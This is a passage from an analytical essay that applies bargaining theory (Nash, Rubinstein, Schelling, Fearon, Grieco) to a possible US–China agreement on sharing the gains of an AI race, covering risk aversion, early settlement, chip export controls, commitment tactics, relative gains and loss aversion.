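Forethought's result depends mostly on the assumption that states value resources logarithmically. If each state valued them linearly, so that twice as much was always worth twice as much, the race would be worth its average outcome to each state. The two averages add up to 10,001 units, including the one unit the loser keeps, so an agreement would create no surplus. It would then have to prevent some loss to be worth signing. If the race carried a 10 per cent risk of a catastrophe that left both sides with nothing, it would be worth about 9,000 units to the two together, and an agreement that removed the risk would create a surplus of about 1,000.

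The table compares these cases, along with the square-root scale from the earlier example, which lies between the logarithmic and the linear.

| How both states value resources | Surplus at even odds | Surplus when one side is 90% likely to win | US chance of winning for which an equal split suits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmically | 98% | 60% | 8–92% |
| By square root | 49% | 18% | 30–70% |
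| Linearly | None | None | None |
| Linearly, with a 10% risk of catastrophe | 10% | 10% | 44–56% |

An agreement can benefit both states even if their attitudes to risk differ. If China valued resources logarithmically and the United States linearly, the surplus at even odds would still be 49 per cent, although the United States would want slightly more than half.

A government might also care only about being ahead of its rival. Any terms that put one state ahead would put the other behind, so an agreement could help both only by preventing a catastrophe. If parity were worth half as much as being ahead and the risk of catastrophe were 10 per cent, both would accept parity over the same narrow range of odds as in the last row.

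The most realistic scale depends on what a government wants. A government that mainly wants its people to be safe and prosperous could manage with a small part of the resources that Forethought has in mind and would gain little from more, which favours something like the logarithmic scale. A government that wants to spread its ideology as far as possible might value each additional unit about as much as the last. Fearon thinks it plausible that leaders are averse to risk, because they normally want to keep their territory and power. He compares a leader who seeks risk to a compulsive gambler, who keeps accepting bets until he can expect to lose the state and the regime. He doubts that many leaders have been like this, though Hitler may have been.

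The question of whether a government is risk-averse has no meaning until someone specifies what is being measured. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, argues that the usual economic definition of risk aversion works only for a goal with measurable, equal steps, such as money. In his example, an investor faces an uncertain interest rate over ten years. Under one utility function, the investor is risk-seeking over the interest rate but risk-averse over the final sum, although the decision is the same. Most international decisions involve several aims with no common unit. O'Neill proposes other definitions that do not need such steps, but the logarithmic and linear scales compared here do. Forethought calls its units arbitrary, but it matters whether they stand for energy, territory or influence, because a government that values energy logarithmically need not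 value influence that way.

O'Neill also objects to inferring leaders' attitudes to risk from their actions, because even a cautious leader will choose an uncertain course if it offers enough. Scholars have called Britain and France risk-acceptant for intervening in the Suez crisis, for example, but the intervention alone doesn't show that they were. A better test for our purposes is to ask whether a government would give up a 90 per cent chance of controlling nearly everything for a guaranteed half. Only the logarithmic row of the table implies that it would.

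A government may do too little about risk even when its citizens dislike it. Stone (2009), in *Risk in International Politics*, argues that representative governments invest too little in public goods that insure against risk. The benefits are unevenly spread, so the median voter wants less of this insurance than would be best overall. However, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, which tests its predictions on a random sample of international agreements, finds that states more often limit an agreement's duration when they face more uncertainty and are relatively more averse to risk. This suggests that attitudes to risk affect how governments write treaties, but it is much weaker evidence about how a government would choose between half the future and a chance at all of it.

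So we shouldn't treat the 98 per cent as an estimate. We can be more confident that any aversion to risk over a fixed total creates some surplus, and that preventing a catastrophe creates more.

### Settling early or waiting

Two states can insure each other against losing the AI race only while each might still lose it. Forethought argues that they should therefore reach an agreement as early as possible, even if one of them is already well ahead.

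The argument assumes that p is a fair forecast. If both governments use all the available evidence, neither can predict which way the odds will move, because they would already have adjusted p to take account of it. The average of tomorrow's possible odds must then equal today's odds, a property that mathematicians call a *martingale*. The other step concerns the shape of the surplus. Its second derivative,

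S″(p) = −16(ln 10)² × (10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))),

is negative for every p. The surplus therefore loses more when the odds move one way than it gains when they move equally far the other way.

Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning, which makes the surplus 8,409 units. After a year of further development, that chance will be either 70 or 90 per cent, with equal probability. The surplus will then be 9,353 units at 70 per cent or 6,016 at 90 per cent, an average of 7,685. Waiting a year therefore reduces the expected surplus by 724 units.

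The two sides don't lose equally from the delay. The table shows what each would get if they split the surplus evenly whenever they settle, though other divisions are possible, depending on bargaining strength.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Settle now, at 80% | 5,789 | 4,211 |
| Settle in a year, at 70% | 5,308 | 4,692 |
| Settle in a year, at 90% | 6,989 | 3,011 |
| Certainty equivalent of waiting | 6,091 | 3,759 |

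The United States, the likely winner, would rather wait, because waiting is worth 6,091 units to it and settling now is worth 5,789. China, the likely loser, wants to settle now. But China can offer better terms today, such as 6,150 units for the United States and 3,850 for itself, which both would prefer to waiting. Forethought bases this conclusion on the Coase theorem, which says that parties who can bargain freely and without cost will find an arrangement that wastes nothing. Forethought adds that the compensation comes out of the surplus that would otherwise be lost.

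The 724-unit figure overstates how much there is to share, because most of it comes from a rise in the US no-agreement value, and the two states would still have 10,000 units to divide next year. By waiting, they lose certainty about their shares. The two certainty equivalents in the last row add up to about 9,850, so an immediate deal is better by only about 150 units. The loss from delay is far larger if the talks might collapse in the meantime, or if a year of racing could end in catastrophe. There could also be no loss if the two sides disagree about the odds and the extra year brings them closer together.

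Waiting also lets the parties learn things they can use, a benefit that Forethought's formula omits. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, explains when advance knowledge is worth having. In his simplest model, people with identical holdings of corn don't know whether the next harvest will be good or bad, and can't change it. They should pay nothing for a public forecast, because they will all end up with the same corn with or without it. A person who hears the forecast alone can profit greatly by trading on it. A public forecast becomes valuable to everyone once people can choose how to invest, since they can then put their resources where they will yield something. *The Two Faces of Information* models both how public information makes it harder for people to insure one another and how it helps them prepare for what is coming.

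For two states in an AI race, information about who will win mostly shifts bargaining power. Each has a reason to spy on the other to get it first, even though both would do better to settle before either knows, which is a good reason to agree early on each state's share of the benefits. That reasoning gives little support for fixing technical rules early, because learning whether anyone can control a superintelligence, or which limits inspectors can verify, lets the parties write a better agreement.

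A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* disputes that such deals must be made early or not at all. The commenter suggests that some kinds of agent might compensate the losers afterwards, as if everyone had bought insurance beforehand, but concedes that some agents may not be capable of this in time. A state that expects to lose would therefore be unwise to rely on being compensated.

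### Agreeing before the parties understand the terms

One danger of early deals, which Forethought discusses at length, is that the parties would be dividing up something enormous before they understood what it was worth. A state might later realise that it judged badly even given what it could have known at the time. This is worse than the regret that comes with any insurance contract, since a homeowner whose house never burns down has not made a mistake by paying the premiums. An example of such bad judgment comes from the 1990s, when the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for an equal share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, and they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* describes how the prospect of radical change gives people a reason to make agreements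 beforehand, but also makes it harder to know what those agreements should contain.

One remedy is to make the deal temporary. Forethought suggests that a first agreement could cover only the resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. This fits *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001), which models agreements whose division of gains becomes clear only with experience. It finds that greater uncertainty about that division makes states more likely to limit an agreement's duration and renegotiate.

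But an expiry date removes some of the insurance. Suppose two states with even odds agree to equal shares, but must renegotiate once the odds have moved to 90–10 in favour of one of them. If they again split the surplus evenly, each faces an even chance of getting 6,989 units or 3,011. The certainty equivalent of that gamble is 4,587, about 8 per cent less than the 5,000 each would have had under a permanent deal. If the odds have moved to 99–1, it is only 2,052. Renegotiation therefore does little harm when the odds have barely changed, but severe harm when the race is nearly over. Forethought also warns that both sides might rush to strengthen their positions before the deadline, which could cause the original deal to collapse.

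Forethought cites *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) as a precedent. Twelve governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed it before anyone knew what the continent's resources were worth. Seven states claimed territory there, and several of the claims overlapped. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Antarctic Treaty*, the treaty froze these claims without recognising or rejecting them. It also provided for a review after 30 years, which Forethought thinks may have made it acceptable.

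The treaty came into force in 1961, so the 30 years ended in 1991, while its members were arguing over whether to allow mining. They had already negotiated a convention to regulate mining, but Australia and France refused to bring it into force and pushed for environmental protection instead, which led to a protocol that banned mining. The ban has no expiry date, although people often assume it ends in 2048. Lifting it before then would take unanimous agreement among the treaty's decision-making members, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*. From 2048, any one of them can request a review conference, but strict conditions would still apply to lifting the ban.

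A review clause of this kind avoids much of the danger of an expiry date, because the old terms continue unless the parties agree to change them. Antarctica was also an easier case than AI, because no member was about to gain control of the whole continent by 1991. A state that expected a decisive strategic advantage in AI would have much less reason to let the old terms stand.

Another remedy is a clause that cancels the deal if it proves badly conceived. Forethought proposes letting an agreed future AI model decide whether one of the parties seriously misjudged the terms, given what that party could have known when it signed. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake, but not usually for poor judgement alone. It is hard to tell a real mistake from the regret of a state that has since learned it would have won without the deal.

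If leaving is too easy, an agreement won't survive the discovery that it favours one side. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models an agreement that favours one of two parties. Neither knows which one, and either can leave at any time. Suppose the agreement pays the favoured party an average of 3 per period and the other nothing, while each gets 1 without it. Together they average 3 per period with the agreement and 2 without it. Both stay as long as each thinks it has at least a one-in-three chance of being the favoured party. Once the first payment reveals which party is favoured, the other leaves at once. With free exit, every such agreement eventually ends, even though it is worth more in total than having none. The paper gives the example of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which the United States disabled in 2019 after repeated rulings against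 its use of protective tariffs.

A voiding clause in an AI agreement would therefore need to penalize leaving or make it difficult, but then a state with a genuine grievance might not be able to leave either. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Forethought and finm, suggested going further and agreeing only on general principles, which wiser successors could interpret fairly. That avoids locking in foolish details, but states would have to trust the interpreters, and the winner of a race might control them.

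Limiting how much the parties commit may be the most promising remedy. Forethought suggests, for deals between individuals, that nobody should be able to stake more than perhaps 10 per cent of their eventual claim. In its model of the two powers, if the winner gave the loser that share, or 1,000 of its 10,000 units, each state's certainty equivalent at even odds would rise from 100 to about 3,000, more than halfway to the 5,000 of an equal split. If the United States were 90 per cent likely to win, its certainty equivalent would rise from 3,981 to 7,225, and China's from 2.5 to 1,246. Nine-tenths of the resources would remain uncommitted, so a misjudgement would do far less damage. The winner would still have to hand over the promised resources once the loser could no longer force it to, so proposals for such deals rely on new means of enforcement.

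## How bargaining strength divides the gains

In the running example, both states gain if the leader's share is between 40 and 80, but the leader wants it near 80 and the follower wants it near 40. The share they agree on depends on what each could get without the other, how well each can withstand delay, and whether either can make a demand it cannot take back.

### Splitting the surplus

Nash (1950) showed in *The Bargaining Problem* that only one outcome meets four conditions for a reasonable bargain. The parties don't settle for terms if other terms would be better for both. If their positions are identical, they gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome, and neither does changing the units used to measure each party's satisfaction. The outcome that meets these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their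 no-agreement values.

If the leader's share is x, it gains x − 40 and the follower gains 80 − x, so the product is

(x − 40)(80 − x).

This is largest at x = 60, where each state gains 20 and the product is 400. At 50 or 70 it is only 300. Nash's solution therefore gives 60 to the leader and 40 to the follower. When the parties can transfer value one for one, as here, the rule simply splits the surplus equally:

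leader's share = 50 + (leader's no-agreement value − follower's no-agreement value) / 2.

The result is different when the states are averse to risk. In Forethought's logarithmic model, with the United States 90 per cent likely to win, splitting the surplus resources equally gives it 6,989 units and China 3,011. Nash's rule, which is applied to how much the states value the resources, gives the United States about 8,850 units and China about 1,150. China would be close to ruin without a deal, so it would concede a lot to secure its first thousand units. Risk aversion therefore makes an agreement worthwhile but also weakens the bargaining position of the state more likely to lose.

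Nash's conditions are open to dispute. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces the condition about unchosen options and finds a different unique solution, in which each party gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained. This solution still gives 60 and 40 in the running example, and in Forethought's model it gives the United States about 8,490 units and China about 1,510.

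Nash also assumed that the parties are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He considered only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without its consent. But states competing over AI can affect each other without consent in many ways, such as by cutting off a rival's supply of chips.

### Spending on a better fallback

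Suppose the leader's no-agreement value rises from 40 to 50 and the follower's falls from 20 to 10. The surplus is still 40, but the leader now gets 70 and the follower 30. The leader should be willing to give up as much as 10 to bring about this change, although it adds nothing to the two states' total.

Controls on chip exports can change the terms of an AI agreement, because training and running frontier AI takes enormous numbers of advanced chips. The United States began restricting China's access to these chips, and to the equipment for making them, in October 2022, and has both tightened and loosened the rules since. It justified the controls as protecting national security, but they can affect an agreement whether or not anyone intended that. China's programme to build up its own chip industry, which is older than the controls, counteracts their effect.

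If that programme brought the follower's no-agreement value back up to 20 while the leader's stayed at 50, the split would be 65 and 35. If the controls also reduce the leader's payoff by 4 and the chip programme reduces the follower's by 4, they end up with 61 and 31, a combined 8 less than the original 60 and 40. Yet the follower would get only 30 if it gave up its programme while the controls stayed in place, and the leader would get only 60 if there were neither controls nor a chip programme.

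A leader can even improve its terms by hurting itself, as long as it hurts the follower more. If lost chip sales cut the leader's no-agreement value to 38 while the controls cut the follower's to 10, the leader's share rises from 60 to 64. But the leader risks getting only 38 if the talks fail.

This leverage depends on the controls ending, or at least easing, once the follower signs. If they would reduce the follower's payoff by 10 with or without an agreement, the agreement is worth only 90 in total. The surplus is still 40, and splitting it evenly gives the follower 30 and the leader 60, the same as the leader would get without the controls. The follower is worse off, but the leader's terms are no better. To win concessions with its controls, the United States would need to be willing to lift some of them, and China would need to believe this. But the chips it then sold could help China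 catch up. An American government that values its lead above any likely agreement may reasonably prefer to keep the controls, but it can't then expect China to make concessions in return for lifting them.

### Who can afford to wait

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the bargaining process that Nash's solution leaves out. One party proposes a division, and the other accepts or refuses it. A party that refuses makes the next proposal, and the two keep alternating, with no limit on the number of rounds, until one accepts. Each party values a later gain less than an immediate one, so delay makes an agreement worth less to both. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain one round from now is worth 90 per cent of the same gain today.

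Suppose the leader's discount factor is 0.9 and the follower's is 0.8. Let x be the fraction of the surplus that the leader gets when it proposes, and y the fraction that the follower gets when it proposes. The leader need only offer the follower as much as the follower could expect by refusing and making the next proposal, so

1 − x = 0.8y.

By the same reasoning, the follower offers the leader

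1 − y = 0.9x.

Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.71.

The leader, which is more patient than the follower, gets about 71 per cent of the surplus if it proposes first and about 64 per cent if the follower does. With a surplus of 40, its total share is 69 in the first case and 66 in the second, compared with 60 under an equal split. The two sides agree in the first round because both can work out what would happen if they didn't.

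A government is patient in this sense if delay does it little harm. It may need a quick deal because it faces an election, or because it thinks each month of racing could bring a catastrophe. The state that takes the danger more seriously is therefore likely to get worse terms, so it may pretend to be less worried than it is. That would make it harder for either side to see how much they could gain from an agreement.

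The division also depends heavily on whether each party loses a fixed amount or a percentage with each round of delay. If the loss is a fixed amount, Rubinstein finds that the party that loses less per round gets everything when it proposes first. This holds even if the losses are almost equal, which is hard to believe of any real negotiation.

### Staying in the race or walking out

A leader's payoff of 40 might be what it gets while the talks continue, or what it would get only by ending them. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argue that economists often confuse the two. Under the *outside-option principle*, an option that requires a party to leave the talks should affect the deal only if the party would take it, because a threat to leave a good offer for something worse isn't credible. In their experiment, this principle predicted the results well compared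 with the usual method of treating such options as fallbacks in Nash's bargaining solution.

The table shows the leader's share under each interpretation, assuming that the states are equally patient and can exchange offers quickly. In the last column, neither state gets anything until it leaves or signs.

| Leader's and follower's alternatives | Leader's share if both get these while talking | Leader's share if each must leave to get them |
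|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | 60 | 50 |
| 50 and 10 | 70 | 50 |
| 65 and 20 | 72.5 | 65 |

In the last column, the leader gains nothing when its alternative improves from 40 to 50, because leaving would still be no better than accepting half. Once the alternative is worth 65, the follower has to match it but needn't offer more.

The leader keeps training models and the follower keeps building chip factories while they negotiate, so the middle column describes AI talks more closely, and a better position in the race should bring better terms even if no one threatens to leave. An exclusive pact with allies would affect the terms differently if the leader could sign it only by abandoning the talks. If that pact were worth 45 to the leader, mentioning it should not persuade a follower already offering 60 to offer more.

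The split also depends on what each side fears from delay. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) distinguish between bargainers who settle because they are impatient and those who settle because the talks might break down. In both cases, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small, but only with the right disagreement point. For bargainers who fear a breakdown, that point is what each would get after one. If the two states mainly feared a catastrophe worth 0 to both, they would split the whole 100 equally, and the leader's advantage in the race would have little effect on the split.

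Delay can also favour one side by changing the states' positions in the race. Suppose both states expect the values of their alternatives to an agreement to move from 40 and 20 today to 50 and 10 in a year, and each would lose 5 from a year's delay. By waiting, the leader would get 70 − 5 = 65 and the follower 30 − 5 = 25. Settling now saves the combined 10 they would lose by waiting. If they split that saving equally, the leader gets 70 today and the follower 30, so the follower's expected weakness next year already reduces its share today.

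Busch and Wen's *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (1995) comes closest to describing two states that can speed up or slow down their AI programmes between offers. It adds to Rubinstein's model a game that the parties play in every period without an agreement, which determines what each gets in that period. When the players are patient, the model has many equilibria, and some involve delay even though both sides are rational and fully informed. The theory therefore no longer gives a single prediction for two such states.

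### Demands that a state cannot take back

A party can also improve its terms by making itself unable to accept worse ones. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Just saying that he won't go higher is unconvincing. But he can make an enforceable bet with someone else that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He is then better off walking away than paying more, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

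Governments can use legislatures and public opinion to strengthen their bargaining position by limiting what they can concede. Schelling observes that American negotiators have a firmer position when the law limits their concessions and Congress won't meet in time to change it. A treaty also needs the consent of two-thirds of the United States Senate. If the follower is sure that the Senate would reject anything below 70 for the United States, it should accept 30, which is still more than the 20 it would get without an agreement. Leaders can also make it harder for themselves to back down by publicly calling every concession a surrender, though Schelling notes that democratic and totalitarian governments may differ in how well they can tie themselves to public opinion.

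The tactic is dangerous because both sides can use it. Suppose each state can either stay flexible or publicly commit to a demand that leaves the other only 5 better off than with no agreement. The table gives the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower stays flexible | Follower commits |
|---|---|---|
| Leader stays flexible | 60, 40 | 45, 55 |
| Leader commits | 75, 25 | 40, 20 |

Each state would like to commit if it expects the other to stay flexible. If they must choose at the same time, without knowing the other's choice, there is an equilibrium in which each commits with 75 per cent probability. The talks then fail 56 per cent of the time, and each state's expected gain from negotiating is only about 9, whereas each would gain 20 if both stayed flexible. Schelling compares this to bargainers whose binding letters cross in the post. He suggests that parties who fear this outcome may agree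 to keep the talks secret, since a public pledge works only if the public can see whether the negotiator kept it.

Threats raise a similar difficulty. Schelling studies threats that a party would have no reason to carry out once they had failed. A leader might threaten to cut off all chip sales if the follower refuses its terms, but after the refusal it would give up revenue for nothing. For the threat to be believed, the leader would need a way to make the cut-off automatic, or a reputation that it would lose by backing down. A threat to keep racing is more believable because the leader would probably do that anyway.

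States can also bargain over the agenda. In Schelling's example, two projects each cost 3, and each is worth 2 to A and 4 to B. If the parties discuss them separately, B has to pay for both, because each costs A more than it is worth to A. If B can refuse to do either unless A does one, A agrees, because it gets 4 from the two projects at a cost of 3. Similarly, a follower that wants chips could refuse to discuss AI limits unless export controls are on the agenda, and a leader that thinks the follower needs the limits anyway could insist on negotiating the two separately.

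### Why a lasting agreement can be harder to reach

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Krasner argued that states dealing with broadcasting, radio frequencies, telecommunications and satellite sensing mostly disagreed about which point on the *Pareto frontier* to choose. The frontier is the set of terms that can't be improved for one party without making them worse for another, and in the running example it includes every division of the 100. Krasner saw this disagreement as a bigger problem in these areas than cheating, which political scientists have often treated as the main obstacle to cooperation. He explains which point is chosen by the states' interests and relative power.

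Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that almost every agreement faces both a bargaining problem and an enforcement problem, because states have to choose terms before they can enforce them. In his model, states first hold out over which of two deals to adopt, until one concedes. They then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each may be tempted to break the deal.

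In the second stage, a state receives z a year by complying. It can get a larger amount, a, by cheating until its rival notices and responds, which takes Δ years. After that, cooperation ends for good and the state loses c a year. If it discounts the future at a rate r, it complies as long as

rΔ ≤ ln((a + c) / (a − z)).

Suppose that a = 20, c = 1 and the discount rate is 10 per cent, which are again invented figures. Under equal terms, with z = 0.5, the agreement survives if the response to cheating takes less than about nine months. A state that gets only 0.2 from the agreement is more tempted to cheat, so the response has to come within about seven months. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, both limits double. States that care more about the future therefore find agreements easier to enforce, as earlier theorists had said.

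But caring about the future also makes states hold out longer in the first stage. Better terms are worth more if they will last, and conceding next year is little worse than conceding now. In Fearon's illustration, the better deal is worth 1 a year to the state that gets it, the worse deal is worth 0, and each state loses 5 without an agreement. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the states take a year on average to agree in the least efficient equilibrium. At 2 per cent, his formula gives five years.

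The effect persists when neither state knows how much the other loses without an agreement. A state that loses little then holds out to prove it. In Fearon's version of this case, where losses range from 1 to 2 and the discount rate is 10 per cent, a state with a loss of 1.25 would hold out for about nine years, and one with a loss of 1.75 for about a year and a half.

A shorter agreement should therefore be easier to reach, because the parties have less to win by holding out. This favours Forethought's idea of a first deal covering about 20 years, even though the parties would give up the insurance that a longer deal offers. They would have the strongest reason to hold out over terms that AI systems would enforce permanently.

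Fearon's main historical case is the nuclear arms race of the 1950s, which is also the closest parallel to using chip controls as leverage. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Other scholars concluded that American officials preferred the arms race to any conceivable agreement, but Fearon thinks Dulles was holding out for better terms he expected to get later. The two states did not sign their first agreement limiting strategic arms until 1972, and by then the Soviet Union had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. An American government that expects chip controls to wear China down is making a similar bet.

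A deadline can end a stand-off, but only if the parties believe in it. Fearon notes that the decisive concessions in the Kennedy Round of trade talks came in 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass three times. The arrival of AGI would be a far more serious deadline, but no one knows when it will come, so each side can convince itself that there is time to keep bargaining.

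Fearon presents these cases as a preliminary assessment rather than a full test. His result is clearest when only two deals are possible. If states can offer any compromise, whether long delays occur depends on what each state knows about the other and which equilibrium they are in.

### What the models cannot predict

Laboratory experiments give some idea of how far to trust this theory, because researchers can set the alternatives and the cost of delay. In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied the discount factors, the outside options, the chance that bargaining would end and who moved first. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and bargainers often wasted some of what they could have shared. People without an outside option demanded more than the theory says they should. Even so, where the theory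 predicted a larger difference between two situations, behaviour tended to differ more. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* also finds that learning and fairness, including a tendency to refuse unequal offers, affect the outcome. A follower offered 25 might refuse it, although the theory says it should accept anything above 20.

Small changes in procedure can reverse a prediction. In Rubinstein's model, two parties with discount factors of 0.9 divide the surplus about 53 to 47 in favour of the one that proposes first. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, let both parties commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. As the game becomes very long and the cost very small, the advantage passes to the party that responds to the first proposal. Adding another possible partner can also allow a wide range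 of results. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can choose between two buyers, and find that the price can be anywhere from half to all of what the keener buyer would pay.

Diplomats don't take turns on a fixed schedule, and nobody knows the discount factor of the Chinese or American government. The models still give good reason to expect the leader to demand more if its position in the race improves. But we can't use them to predict whether it will ask for 62 or 75, how long the follower will resist, or whether both governments will have committed themselves to incompatible demands before the talks begin.

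## Who bears the losses, and when a party refuses

An agreement can be cheap for two states taken together and still fail, because each state looks only at its own losses with and without it. Suppose that without an agreement the leader expects to end up 25 worse off than it is today, and the follower 40 worse off. (These figures are invented, and unlike those in the running example they measure losses from each state's present position.)

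| Terms | Leader's loss | Follower's loss | Total loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 25 | 40 | 65 | – |
| 15 and 15 | 15 | 15 | 30 | Both sign |
| 28 and 2 | 28 | 2 | 30 | Leader refuses |
| 22 and 35 | 22 | 35 | 57 | Both sign |

If each state loses 15 under an agreement, both are better off than with no agreement. If the leader loses 28 and the follower loses 2, the total is the same, but the leader refuses because it would lose only 25 without a deal. The leader would accept terms under which it loses 22 and the follower loses 35, even though their combined loss is nearly twice as large.

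The follower could make the 28-and-2 terms acceptable to the leader with a *side payment*, which is compensation to a party that an agreement would otherwise leave worse off. If it paid the leader 13, each would lose 15, and any payment between 3 and 38 would leave both better off than they would be with no agreement. But the weaker state would then be paying the stronger one to accept a limit, which may be hard to defend at home even when it is a good deal.

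### What a limit on AI takes away

Whether the leader or the follower loses more from a limit depends on where the negotiators set it. If the leader's best systems are at 10 on some scale of capability and the follower's are at 7, a freeze would keep the gap at 3 while it lasted, so the follower could not catch up and the leader could not pull further ahead. A ceiling of 11 for both would let the follower close the gap, and the leader would lose its lead. A ceiling of 9 would force the leader to withdraw systems it already uses but barely affect the follower, which is how terms like 28 and 2 could arise.

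Under a limit, AI companies also lose the sales they expected from their next systems, and chipmakers lose customers. The state with the larger AI industry probably loses more in total, though a state counting on AI for economic growth could lose more relative to the size of its economy. Armed forces give up improvements in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and autonomous weapons. This loss matters most to a state that hopes AI will make up for a weakness elsewhere.

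Inspections risk revealing a leader's methods to a follower that lacks them, while the follower may want to conceal how far behind it is or which chips it has obtained despite export controls. The stakes in a monitored pause can therefore be unequal even if the rules are the same for both. If AI systems enforced the terms, each side would also risk its own losses if those systems failed.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

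So far each state has cared only about its own result. Political scientists of the realist school think that states also care about *relative gains*, meaning how much they get compared with their rivals. With no world government to protect it, a state has to worry that its partner will one day use a larger gain against it. Joseph Grieco made this case against more optimistic theories of cooperation in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He proposed that a state values an agreement at

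U = V − k(W − V),

where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's and k measures its sensitivity to the gap between them. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, works through a case in which a state would get 25 and its partner 60. With k at 0.7, the agreement is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the state, which just accepts. With k at 0.8, it would be worth −3 and the state would refuse a gain of 25 because its partner was getting more.

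Lieshout uses the case to show that the formula doesn't fit Grieco's other claim, that a state will reject any arrangement in which its partner gains more. More importantly, he objects that Grieco ignores what happens after a refusal. A state may hate that its ally would gain far more from an alliance but still join if a common enemy would otherwise destroy it.

We can meet this objection by applying the formula to the no-agreement outcome as well. In the running example, the leader gets 40 without an agreement and the follower gets 20. If k is 0.5, the leader values that outcome at 50, because it also values being 20 ahead. It would now reject a share of 45, which would put it 10 behind. The table shows which shares both states would accept if they were equally sensitive to the gap.

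| Sensitivity k | Leader's share that both accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 to 80 |
| 0.5 | 50 to 70 |
| 1 | 53 to 67 |
| 5 | 58 to 62 |

The range of agreements both states would accept narrows as they care more about the gap between them, but it never disappears. Splitting the surplus equally gives each state 20 more than it would get without an agreement and leaves the gap unchanged, so both prefer this split however much they care about the gap. In this setting, concern about relative gains can block an agreement only if the states can't adjust the terms finely enough.

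Such concerns do more harm once the agreement is in force. In the earlier example with a 60 per cent risk of catastrophe, a state got 50 if both sides held back and 40 if it raced alone, so it had no reason to cheat. But racing alone would leave its rival with only 4, and a state with k above about 0.28 would value that outcome at more than 50. The trust dilemma would then become a Prisoner's Dilemma.

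Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but argued that the problem generally shrinks as the number of states grows. Lieshout's case shows why if we add a third state that stays outside the agreement and gains nothing. With k at 1, the state that gets 25 would refuse if it compared itself only with the partner that gets 60. If it compares itself with the average of the other two, which is 30, the agreement is worth 20 to it and it accepts. Mosher (2003) disputes Snidal's conclusion, arguing that states care about percentage gains and that the existing analysis adds states only by breaking up old ones. Even if Snidal is right, his argument gives little reason to expect the problem to shrink for AI, because the United States and China each have only one close rival.

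In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Robert Powell wrote that existing work generally traced the disagreement between the two schools to different assumptions about what states want. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a post on a political scientist's blog, explains that he found this unsatisfactory because no evidence about behaviour can settle the argument if theorists simply assume that states care about relative gains. Powell instead used a state's security situation to explain how much it cares about them. According to an essay from E-International Relations, the result is that the prospects for cooperation are bleak when fighting costs little, and better when it costs enough to prevent conflict.

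Grieco, Powell and Snidal later debated Powell's and Snidal's models in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other important reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains.

For AI, Powell's approach is the most useful of the three because it distinguishes between kinds of benefit. The follower can't easily threaten anyone with a cancer drug that the leader's AI systems discovered, but it can train military systems on chips the leader shares. The leader should therefore mind an unequal division of medicines much less than one of computing power. Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence is also relevant, because a state that no rival can conquer has less to fear from a rival's gains.

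### What a government counts as a loss

People often dislike losing something more than they like gaining the same amount, which psychologists call *loss aversion*. In experiments that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, the typical participant weighed losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains. A government that gave up 15 to gain 25 would be 10 better off. But if it weighed losses this way, the 15 would count as 33.75, more than the 25 it would gain, and it would refuse.

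The leader in the opening example could make this mistake with the terms under which each side loses 15, by counting the 15 as a loss and the avoided loss of 25 as a benefit. That mixes two reference points. If the leader measures everything from today's position, refusing is also a loss and counts as 56.25, so signing is better. If the leader measures from the no-agreement outcome, signing is a gain of 10 with no loss. A government that sticks to either reference point signs. The mixed version is easy to fall into because people can see the concessions but not the damage that the agreement prevented.

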